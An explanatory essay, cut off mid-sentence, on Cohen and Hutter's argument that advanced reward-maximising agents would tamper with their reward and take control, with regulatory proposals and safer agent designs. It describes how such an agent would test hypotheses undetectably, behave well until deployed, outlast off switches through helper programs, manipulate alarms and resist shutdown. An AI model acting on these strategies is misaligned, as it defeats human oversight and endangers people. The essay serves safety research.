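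In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that nobody has a convincing way to turn a sentence, such as an instruction to improve the world, into a program that chooses actions as the sentence's author intended. He doesn't claim that this is impossible, but until someone manages it, designers have to convey the goal through observations, such as those from a camera, a keyboard or a feed of economic data.

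After some time, the agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera records. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent's computer than the camera image is. (There are other models, such as one in which reward is the number that travels down the wire from the camera.) The designers want the agent to believe the distal model, because the box is defined so that an agent trying to raise its number would be trying to improve the world.

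As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are always the same, so ordinary experience cannot separate the hypotheses. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $h$ is the agent's history so far, then

$$\frac{P(\text{camera} \mid h)}{P(\text{box} \mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})} \times \frac{P(h \mid \text{camera})}{P(h \mid \text{box})}$$

Both hypotheses predict the history equally well, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Another million days of good behaviour with correct rewards would not change them either.

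The agent can learn more by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper has 1 written on it. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The camera records the number on the paper, so the agent gets a reward of 1, which rules out the box hypothesis.

The opposite result was impossible because the reward arrives through the camera. An agent's observations can refute the idea that reward tracks the state of the world, but not the idea that it tracks the signal. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

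The same problem can arise in agents that infer people's goals by watching what they do, an approach some researchers favour called inverse reinforcement learning. Such an agent might conclude that people acted to bring about good outcomes. But their actions also reliably put a record of human behaviour into the agent's computer, and the agent might conclude that this was their purpose. It would then have an incentive to take over the computer and keep such records coming. Cohen thinks this agent might find the unintended explanation less plausible than an RL agent would find its equivalent, but that the incentive is of the same kind.

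### Why a sheet of paper would not be enough

An agent that has refuted the box hypothesis has a reason to remove anything that might stop it from receiving a 1 at every future step. Leaving the paper in place is not enough, because it can fall, and people who notice it will take it away or switch the agent off. Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as possible threats.

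An agent can always use more energy to make the camera that reads its reward a little safer, but people need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its probability of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Most people would make no effort for such a small improvement. But if failure would mean no reward at all, the improvement adds (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × 1,000,000 = 0.9 years of full reward on average, and the agent's objective does not penalise effort. The agent would therefore make the improvement and then look for another.

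One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea objects that an agent clever enough to build defences against comets could more easily alter its own code and set the memory cell that holds its reward to the maximum. Cohen answers that the agent would still have to protect the computer. An agent that changed its memory and did nothing else would expect people to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day, and would lose all later reward.

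By the same reasoning, an agent too weak to defeat people can be expected not to tamper in any way they could detect, because it would do better by working honestly and keeping its reward. If Cohen is right, good behaviour from a weak agent is weak evidence of what a stronger one would do. This point later became an important part of the case for a ban.

### The six assumptions

*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022) restates and defends the paper's six assumptions, each of which supports a different step of the argument.

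| | Assumption | What the argument needs it for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | The agent thinks of the camera hypothesis |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the costs and benefits of learning | It tests the hypotheses if the answer is worth having |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | The camera hypothesis stays probable enough to matter |
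| 4 | Testing costs little, whichever hypothesis is true | The test is worth running |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it | Some course of action would secure the reward against people |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game it is possible to win | The agent succeeds even though people resist |

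The first four assumptions lead to reward tampering, and the last two turn tampering into a catastrophe. Whether tampering would bring an agent into conflict with people is disputed separately. The argument applies only to agents that plan over a long period and have to learn how the world works, so it does not cover a chess program that knows the rules and only has to find good moves.

Cohen supports the first assumption mainly by arguing that some tasks are impossible to do well without working out what leads to success. An agent treating a depressed patient could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it could form hypotheses about the cause of the depression at least as well as the therapist can. Similarly, to score highly on a long series of unfamiliar video games, each played fifty times, an agent must spend the first few rounds of each game guessing what earns points and testing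 its guesses, then use what it has learned in the remaining rounds.

### What the test is worth

Some invented numbers show how the middle assumptions work together. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 0.1. It earns 0.7 per step by honest work. If the camera hypothesis is true, it would earn 1 per step by showing the camera a 1, a gain of 0.3 per step. If the hypothesis is false, testing it loses the agent 1 unit of reward, the most it could earn in a single step.

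The expected gain from testing is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30, and the expected cost is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent should run the test even though it is 90% sure that the result will be useless. In general, if $p$ is the probability of the camera hypothesis, $g$ the gain per step, $n$ the number of steps left and $c$ the cost of a useless test, testing pays when

$$p\,g\,n > (1-p)\,c$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the agent expects to gain from the test if $p$ is above 1/301, or about 0.33%. The horizon matters just as much. At $p = 0.1$, the agent breaks even with 30 steps left. With only five left, it would expect to gain 0.15 and lose 0.9, so it would leave the paper alone. This is why designers hope myopic agents, which count reward only over a short period, would be safer.

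The same calculation shows how large a "large built-in bias" must be for an agent that uses the universal prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length. In the example, the agent stops testing once the odds against the camera hypothesis exceed 300 to 1, which happens if the camera hypothesis's program is about 8 bits longer than the box hypothesis's. With a million steps left, the difference would have to be about 18 bits. Doubling the horizon makes up for only one extra bit, so if designers could somehow make the camera hypothesis 100 bits longer, the test would be worthwhile only with a horizon of more than 10³⁰ steps.

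The sum also leaves out the risk that people catch the agent running the test. If the test had a 5% chance of getting the agent shut down permanently, the agent would expect to lose 0.05 × 700 = 35 units of honest reward, more than it could gain from the test. To keep this expected loss small, the test must be hard to detect or easy to mistake for something harmless. Cohen expects a brilliant agent to find such a test because it can search a vast range of possible actions.

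### Whether learning might favour the intended hypothesis

Those few bits are the most promising place to attack the argument. Cohen accepts that some agents would have the necessary bias. For an agent that has only ever seen chess positions, "the world is a chessboard and winning earns reward" is a far simpler theory than one involving Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. Such an agent would not test the second theory, and it is hard to see how it could when it can only make chess moves.

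A critic could therefore hope that designers will keep powerful agents in small artificial worlds. Some agents of this kind are useful. AlphaTensor, for example, searches a fairly small set of mathematical objects for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen replies that it took human insight to see that this small problem was worth solving. A very advanced agent could find such problems for itself, so people with goals in the real world would have little reason to confine it. An agent that works in the real world also needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, and it would have to add little to that model to include the camera hypothesis. He also expects developers to give many agents a ready-made model of the world, much as they now start from pretrained networks.

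His other reply is that an agent with such a bias would be dogmatic. A person would find the camera hypothesis reasonable, and an agent that dismissed it without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable ideas and so perform badly. This is a good objection to a general bias against complicated explanations. It is less convincing against a bias designed to target only this hypothesis, since an agent could be closed-minded about the source of its reward without being closed-minded about everything else.

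But nobody has shown how to create such a bias. One of Cohen's interviewers suggests that the designers could teach the agent by holding paper in front of the camera several times during training and signalling, perhaps by pressing a button, that these rewards do not count. Cohen points out that this experience would perfectly fit a modified camera hypothesis, in which reward equals what the camera sees except when someone presses the button. This version is only slightly more complicated than the original, and the box hypothesis is no simpler than before. He allows that many such tricks might add up to a bias large enough to stop the agent from considering any version of the camera hypothesis, and would like people to investigate this.

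On the arithmetic above, the tricks would not have to add many bits to the camera hypothesis. But designers cannot easily check how many they have added, because the agent may think of a shorter version of the hypothesis than they did. For example, a single rule such as "reward is whatever finally reaches my memory" might cover the paper, the button and every later trick.

Cohen notes that even an agent convinced of the box hypothesis might still seek power, to make sure the world went well. With the magic box, this would be good by definition. With a realistic substitute, such as a person typing in how satisfied they are, the agent would at least have to consider that the person might be unhappy about a takeover.

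### Objections to the other steps

Some critics deny that trained agents would pursue reward at all, so they reject the first assumption as Cohen understands it. He considers it obvious that an agent cannot become extremely good at getting reward in general without trying to. Their disagreement is about how training shapes a network's goals.

The second assumption fails for at least one agent, a pessimistic one that Cohen designed. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible theory predicts. Cohen thinks developers are unlikely to produce such an agent by accident, since it is hard to act very competently without also being rational about what to find out.

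Cohen discovered a gap in the fourth assumption after the paper was published. An agent can test the two hypotheses only while it can see its reward. Suppose the designers stop showing it the reward, and the agent knows this but still tries to maximise the reward it would have received. It could then run no experiment to find out which hypothesis is true. Its best plan is to satisfy both as far as it can, by putting a 1 in front of the camera and protecting it, and by using vast resources to raise the number on the box. Since reward cannot exceed 1 under either hypothesis, neither goal would outweigh the other, and people might do very well.

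Cohen concedes that the paper should have stated separately that a test is possible. He defends the omission by arguing that an impossible test has infinite cost, so the assumption that testing has a low cost already excludes this case. That is logically fair, but it means that a class of designs avoids the paper's conclusion, which Cohen and his co-authors had not noticed. His practical reply is that such agents can't refine their understanding of the goal, and that few developers will give up continual learning without a good reason.

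The fifth assumption puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that an agent could not take over. Cohen argues that it belongs there, because calling a takeover impossible is a claim about every plan the agent could ever think of. He thinks someone could meet the burden by sealing an agent and its operator in a secure room and having the agent care only about reward it receives before the door opens. But this would be very hard to arrange, and he doubts that many developers would do it voluntarily.

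One objection to the sixth assumption is that other AI systems, nearly as capable, might keep the dangerous one in check. Cohen thinks they would be poor guards if they were also reward maximisers, because the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them and they would have no reason to refuse. If designers instead set two agents against each other, rewarding one whenever the other failed, he expects the contest to be unstable, since either might gain a small advantage and build on it. This argument assumes that the guards share the dangerous agent's weakness. Guards that do not maximise reward would need some other reason to refuse the offer, and would still have to be capable enough to stop the agent.

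### Why Cohen rejects the usual safeguards

If the argument works, a natural response is to look for safeguards that would make a reward maximiser safe without changing its goal. Cohen's essay reviews many of these and finds most inadequate for very advanced agents.

One proposal is to have a person approve every action. Cohen answers that an agent trying to gain power would have had to avoid suspicion anyway, so the check barely changes its task. The agent would look for a plan in which every step seemed harmless.

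Another proposed safeguard is an off switch. Designers can build an agent that plans as though nobody will ever press a particular button, so that it has no reason to stop people from pressing it. But the agent might already have started a second program to protect its reward. Switching off the agent would leave that program running, and it might be just as capable. Cohen adds that the agent doesn't need to intend the second program as a defence against the switch, because a plan that keeps working when communication fails is a better plan.

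Researchers might also learn to read an agent's intentions from its internal workings. Cohen thinks this would be valuable as an alarm. If operators saw that the agent expected to gain great power, they could shut it down and destroy the machines. They would be left with only "the ashes of a supercomputer", but they would be alive to learn from the mistake and try a different design.

He objects to using the same tool to train the agent. Suppose the designers never give a reward above 0.9, and an alarm goes off whenever the agent predicts a higher one. The alarm would be excellent at detecting tampering, because only tampering could produce such a reward. But training the agent to avoid the alarm would give it a reason to manipulate the alarm, and it could do so by tampering while keeping its reward at or below 0.9.

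These replies are strongest when the agent can outwit everyone involved. They give much less reason to reject the same safeguards for weaker systems, which may fail to find a harmless-looking plan or make mistakes while carrying it out. Cohen would probably agree, since he does not expect AI of human ability to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to create something more advanced. He thinks AI could take another 80 years to reach a dangerous level, though he considers that unlikely.

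### The estimate of more than 35%

Cohen wrote the essay for a competition, run by a philanthropic fund called the Future Fund, on how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. He put the probability at more than 35% if someone deploys artificial general intelligence by 2070, but he set no date for the catastrophe. He reached this estimate by listing the ways people might survive and giving each a probability he considered generous.

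| Way of surviving | Cohen's generous probability |
| --- | --- |
| Governments ban the dangerous kinds of agent and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group or a small alliance stops everyone else, using weapons, spyware or less advanced AI | 15% |
| Such a group stops everyone else using a very advanced AI of a safer design | 13% |
| Nobody stops developers, but fewer than ten ever run such agents carelessly | 3% |
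| Careless developers exist, but every such agent they run happens to violate at least one of the six assumptions | 10% |
| **Total** | **61%** |

The remaining 39% is the chance of catastrophe. Adding the figures assumes that no two ways of surviving can happen together, which gives the highest chance of survival the figures allow. Cohen therefore presents 39% as a minimum and warns readers not to assume that his own estimate is close to it.

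The figure for a ban shows how he worked. He was willing to grant that a suitable law is certainly possible, having drafted one, and gave a 90% chance that the European Union would pass it, 75% for China and 60% for the United States. He allowed 30% for its passing in every wealthy country where AI developers would want to live, and 20% for governments then enforcing it successfully. (Whether any such ban could hold is a separate question.)

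The last 10% is lower than his doubts about individual assumptions might suggest, because an assumption could fail for many agents and still hold for others, and one successful agent would be enough. For instance, he gives a 40% chance that at least 40% of the agents in question would fail to plan rationally about what to learn, but only a 5% chance that at least 90% of them would.

The conclusion is very sensitive to the 10% chance assigned to all such agents violating an assumption. Someone who put that chance at 30% would get a total of 81% and a minimum risk of 19%. At 50%, the total would be 101%, and the method would give no minimum. A reader might choose a higher figure because the assumptions tend to fail together. For example, if the standard way of training agents favoured the box hypothesis, careless developers would benefit as much as careful ones.

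Cohen also makes no allowance for errors in the reasoning from the assumptions to extinction. He points out that computer scientists reviewed the paper before publication, but they evidently missed the unstated assumption that a test is possible. However, he also leaves out other ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and including them would raise the total risk. Almost every number in the estimate is a personal judgement, so it is best read as a record of what someone would have to believe to reach 39%.

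### Banning agents that nobody can test

A policy does not need a precise estimate if the possible loss is large enough. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the 2022 paper, quotes Cohen asking whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody ever deploys such agents. He and Hutter suggested in The Conversation a law banning artificial agents that plan over the long term, using extensive computation, in environments that include people.

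Cohen developed the idea in a 2024 article in *Science* with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent, given the opportunity, might deceive people and escape their control to achieve its goals. Osogami (2025) summarises their position in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* and calls their case compelling.

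Developers of aircraft and medicines can usually test a product before releasing it, but a long-term planning agent is hard to test both safely and informatively. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to take control, the test itself could do irreversible harm. If it doesn't, good behaviour proves little, because an agent that recognises the test can behave well until its developers release it. It may do this if it expects an early attempt to take control to fail, since waiting would then earn it more reward.

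Cohen and his co-authors therefore want regulators to judge a system by what goes into it rather than by how it behaves. If developers have trained it with enough resources that it *might* have the dangerous capabilities, regulators should assume that it does. If it is also a long-term planning agent, they should ban its development, and governments should strictly control the resources needed to build one. Good test results would not exempt a developer from the ban because, in their view, such results are not evidence of safety.

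The proposed ban would not apply to much of AI, including systems that only predict text, however large, and planners too weak to outdo people, because neither counts as a long-term planning agent. It would, however, cover some agents that would have turned out to be harmless. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much people would lose by waiting for a way to distinguish harmless agents from dangerous ones, and advocates of general reward maximisers think they would lose a great deal.

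Regulators would also need a threshold. As Osogami notes, the *Science* article doesn't give one, and the only specific measure it suggests is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a system. Governments already use this measure in milder rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its provider must then meet obligations such as supplying technical documentation. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of adjustable parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, about four times the EU threshold.

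President Biden's October 2023 executive order also centred on training compute, but President Trump later revoked it. Neither the order nor the Act banned building long-term planning agents. Osogami thinks the most autonomous agents could count as a "systemic risk" under the Act, especially if companies connected them to critical infrastructure. This would impose duties on their providers but would not ban the agents.

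### Regulating how long an agent acts alone

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, shares the fear of long-term planning agents but doubts that they can be identified by their training compute. Today's agents get much of their ability from computation after training, when they search through possible plans before acting. A small model with a good search method might be more dangerous than a larger one that answers immediately.

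In his view, counting this later computation as well would not solve the problem. Researchers know much less about how it affects an agent's ability than about how training computation does. Many copies of an agent can work on the same task, perhaps without information about one another, and more copies make it more likely that one will find a harmful shortcut. An agent can also store its results for another to use, so it isn't clear where one calculation ends and the next begins. And if an agent keeps learning while it works, training can't be separated from use.

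He proposes that regulators limit how far an agent may act on its own, no matter how its developers built it. He assumes that single actions are harmless in normal circumstances, because developers can identify and remove the harmful ones. A few actions in a row should also carry little risk, but nobody can be confident that an optimised sequence of thousands or millions is safe. In the simplest version of his rule, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions in a row. For example, a good safety record at 99 actions would permit 100, and a good record at 100 would permit 101.

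The rule has a practical advantage over many earlier safety proposals, which depend on observing the state of the world. Regulators cannot observe everything an agent might affect, but they can list the actions available to it, and the agent can record which ones it takes.

However, the rule relies on the kind of evidence that Cohen and his co-authors distrust. An agent waiting for an opportunity would build a perfect record at 99 steps, 100 and 101. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date by which its developers will have released it. A strict limit could still help by keeping sequences too short for any takeover plan, but each extension would be based on the agent's past good behaviour.

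It is also unclear what counts as one action. An agent might write and start a program in a single step, and the program could then take millions of steps by itself, like the helper that survives the off switch in Cohen's example. Developers could bar agents from starting programs, but that would rule out much of the work companies want agents for. If developers allowed it, regulators would have to count the program's steps as the agent's own and would need a way to trace them.

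## The case for building only altered versions

Limits such as Osogami's restrain an agent from outside. Another possibility is to alter the agent itself so that it has no reason to take control. Cohen and Hutter, who argued that an ordinary reward maximiser would have such a reason, have also designed several alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents one as an exception to the general tendency of agents with goals to seek power.

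The proposals change how far the agent looks ahead, how it explores, what goal it pursues, or how far it may depart from what people do. Most come with theorems, but these rest on strong assumptions, and nearly all the designs make the agent less capable in some way.

### Short episodes in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a design that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. It plans only for the reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets 0 for every remaining step.

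Suppose an episode has 50 steps and BoMAI earns 0.7 per step by honest work. After 10 steps, it sees a way to talk the operator into leaving and starting a program that would guard its reward forever. It would lose the reward from the remaining 40 steps, which is 40 × 0.7 = 28 units. Any gain would come in later episodes, which it doesn't count.

The design needs both the room and the short episodes. An agent with short episodes and an internet connection might interfere with its reward before the episode ends. An agent in a sealed room with a long horizon could persuade the operator to act for it outside, and collect the benefit later.

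However, BoMAI has to learn that events outside cannot help it, which raises the problem of the box and the camera again. Its reward might be the number the operator types, or the number that a memory cell in the computer finally holds. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might gain reward by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the cell.

Cohen and colleagues try to make the second hypothesis improbable from the start by penalising memory. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during one. Every additional cell multiplies the program's starting weight by a fraction the designers choose. If the fraction is 1/10, twelve extra cells make a hypothesis a trillion times less probable. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode only has to track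 the room. A program in which outside events affect the episode's reward also has to track those events, which should take more cells.

The first main theorem is that, in the limit, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses BoMAI's actions in some episodes, and the probability of such an episode rises with the amount BoMAI expects to learn from it. The squares of these probabilities add up to a finite total, so the probabilities must shrink towards zero. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, because they suspect that no person learns everything they could from their observations.

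The safety theorem states that, as the memory penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI uses only harmless models after some point approaches 1. It assumes that the true environment is among BoMAI's hypotheses, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than a true one. To support the last assumption, the researchers found that, among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of RL tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This evidence is weak because it compares models of different tasks, while the assumption compares two models of the same task.

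The theorem's guarantee also has a serious limitation: it holds only "eventually", so BoMAI could use harmful models for some unknown time before then. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans.

The sealed room makes BoMAI much less useful. It can advise a scientist but can't run a laboratory, and any project has to fit into episodes that it treats as unrelated. It also earns reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier answer. They do not consider deception by BoMAI dangerous, because people could keep adjusting the system until it worked. This seems too optimistic for some questions, because bad advice about a reactor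 or a virus can do great harm even if the system giving it has no incentive to affect anything outside the room.

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after he leaves.

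### Why curiosity is dangerous

BoMAI leaves exploration to a person because a learner that explores on its own may do something it cannot undo. Much of RL theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any situation it has left. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine what happens without that assumption.

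The theorem concerns asymptotically optimal agents, meaning those whose expected future reward approaches the best still available in every computable environment. This standard is low in one respect. An agent trapped in a pit counts as optimal, because no other agent could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to almost maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced real-world agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost many other abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means to do so, as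 staff at mental hospitals know.

For the proof, suppose an agent has pressed a red button seven times, with bad results, and never presses it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth press, then gives maximal reward forever. The agent can never rule that environment out, because it fits everything the agent has experienced, and there the agent would fall short of the best possible reward forever. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment must therefore press the button infinitely many times.

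The same reasoning applies to any finite sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at the sequence has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving n separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a 1% risk and 1,000 attempts, this bound is about 1 in 23,000.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and an uncertain one. The uncertain action may give 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it may always give 0. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to its always giving 0, and has a discount factor of 0.9. At the beginning, trying the uncertain action once is worth about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.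 After a failure at step 100, the probability that it always gives 0 is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. From then on the agent does better to choose the safe action, even though the uncertain one may eventually give 1 at every step.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he could never be sure. Most people would call his decision not to jump good judgement. The theorem gives a reason to apply the same standard to machines, because a designer who wants an agent to survive has to give up the guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible in every environment.

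Cohen and colleagues offer a more modest guarantee for an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but people must be able to trust the mentor to avoid whatever disaster worries them, so an agent learning to fly, for example, should have a pilot as its mentor.

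Mentee avoids reckless experiments, but it still maximises expected reward when it isn't exploring. If it inferred from safe observations that it could seize control of its reward, nothing in its design would discourage it from doing so.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, change how the agent plans. Their agent lists its hypotheses about the world from most to least probable, and keeps adding them until together they cover a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any listed hypothesis predicts, and takes the plan whose worst case is best:

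$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the list and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of plan π if hypothesis ν is true. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses and must choose between a familiar plan and a new one.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Reward from familiar plan | Reward from new plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
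| 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses the new plan because it is worth about 0.66 on average, compared with 0.57 for the familiar plan. An agent with β = 0.95 considers the first two hypotheses and chooses the familiar plan, because its worst case is 0.5 and the new plan's is 0.1. With β = 0.65, the agent would consider only the first hypothesis and choose the new plan.

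Such an agent would hardly ever explore, so it too has a mentor. It lets the mentor decide when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case, or when every plan has a worst case of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

Their main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. For any such event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to describe the event or even think of it.

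The reason is that, for every possible E, there is a hypothesis that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no observation can count against this hypothesis, so its probability stays a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true hypothesis's probability. If β is high enough, this hypothesis is always on the agent's list, so every plan that leads to E has a worst case of 0. It makes the pessimistic agent cautious for the same reason that the camera hypothesis makes an ordinary agent dangerous, which is that experience can't refute it.

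The probability that the theorem holds throughout the agent's life is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's starting probability for the true environment. Suppose training under the mentor has raised this to 1/2, and that describing E takes 20 extra bits of program, so that $c_E$ is about one in a million under the universal prior. To keep the risk below 1%, the agent must take account of all but about five billionths of its belief. Each further bit in the description of E halves that figure.

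At any fixed level of pessimism, the guarantee protects people only from events with fairly short descriptions. The description is a program that recognises E from the agent's actions and observations, and this program might be very long for something like a gradual loss of human control. The theorem also protects only against the first occurrence of an event, so if the mentor once disables an alarm, the agent may later do the same.

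The main drawback is that the theorem applies to good novelties, such as the first vaccine, as well as bad ones. Even so, the agent can outperform its mentor by making better use of familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 1/2. The agent learns to take the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. They have no guarantee about how long this learning takes, and the agent is practical to run only if its set of hypotheses is very simple.

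### Goals other than reward

The designs so far still maximise reward but are meant to limit how the agent earns it. Others replace reward with a different goal. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should calculate how good things are from its own learned model of the world. A robot that is supposed to keep a room warm, and is rewarded according to the thermometer reading, can earn reward by holding a match under the thermometer. This wouldn't help if its goal were the room's temperature in its model, because the model would predict a high reading in a cold room.

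The designers would have to identify the part of the agent's model that represents the room's temperature and keep track of it as the model changed. This is difficult because a learning agent builds its model in whatever terms predict best. For goals such as human welfare, the difficulty is close to the problem of turning a sentence into a program that acts as the sentence's author intended, which Cohen says nobody has solved.

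Tom Everitt and several co-authors, including Hutter, studied an agent that rates possible futures using its current reward function. The agent has no reason to tamper with its reward by replacing that function with one that gives higher scores, because it would rate the outcome using the current function. But that function depends on information about the world, so the agent could still gain from another kind of reward tampering, feeding the function false information.

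*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a general theory of such agents. Its version of AIXI can maximise any continuous utility function. A utility function gives a score to each possible history of actions and observations, and it is continuous, roughly, if two histories that agree for long enough must get nearly the same score. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any such function. They are motivated partly by safety, since they think an agent whose goal its users could specify might be useful.

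Giving the agent a goal other than maximizing reward does not make it less capable, since that is just one of the goals it can have. But the change does not make the agent safe. An agent with a different goal may also find power useful, and the theory does not specify a good goal, so the designers have to choose one.

### An agent that prefers to stop

A general utility function also needs a score for histories that end, because some of the programs AIXI uses to model its environment output a few observations and then nothing more. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

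"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that an agent maximising total reward treats death as a reward of 0 forever after. This value follows from how AIXI adds up rewards, so nobody has to program it. The agent therefore avoids death if its rewards are always positive and seeks it if they are always negative.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left and can also end its existence at once, which is worth 0. If every step gives a reward of +1, carrying on is worth 10, so the agent carries on. If every step gives −1, carrying on is worth −10, so the agent chooses death. Martin and colleagues prove that, with non-negative rewards, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that means certain death, provided some other action is worth more than 0. With negative rewards, they prove that it takes such an action whenever one is available.

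This is surprising because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change an RL agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter give an example where it does. One action is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the agent dies before it receives the reward. With rewards discounted by half at each step, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the designers subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1. Always playing safe is now worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

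A designer could try to limit an agent's power by giving it negative rewards. The agent would do its work while it had no way to end its existence, and would switch itself off if it became powerful enough to do so. It would have little reason to protect itself against long-term threats such as asteroids. But it would stop being useful just as it became most capable. It would also have a reason to look for ways to end its existence, and if it expected people to restart it, it might take steps to prevent them from doing so.

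Learning complicates the plan further. Martin and colleagues show that, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the real risk. It may still predict that some action it has never taken would kill it.

The plan also depends on how the designers interpret the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it represents death, and think it is equally natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next. They propose a calculation that in effect assumes the worst continuation. Under that calculation, subtracting 3 from every reward would also lower the worst continuation by 3 per step, so the agent's choices would not change and the brake would disappear. An agent whose probabilities always add up to 1, as a language model's do, has no missing probability to interpret. Its designers would have to decide what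 value it should give to its own death and make sure it learned that value.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Only one of these approaches is already common in commercial AI. When companies train a language model by RL, they usually penalise it for moving away from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a single action, it is

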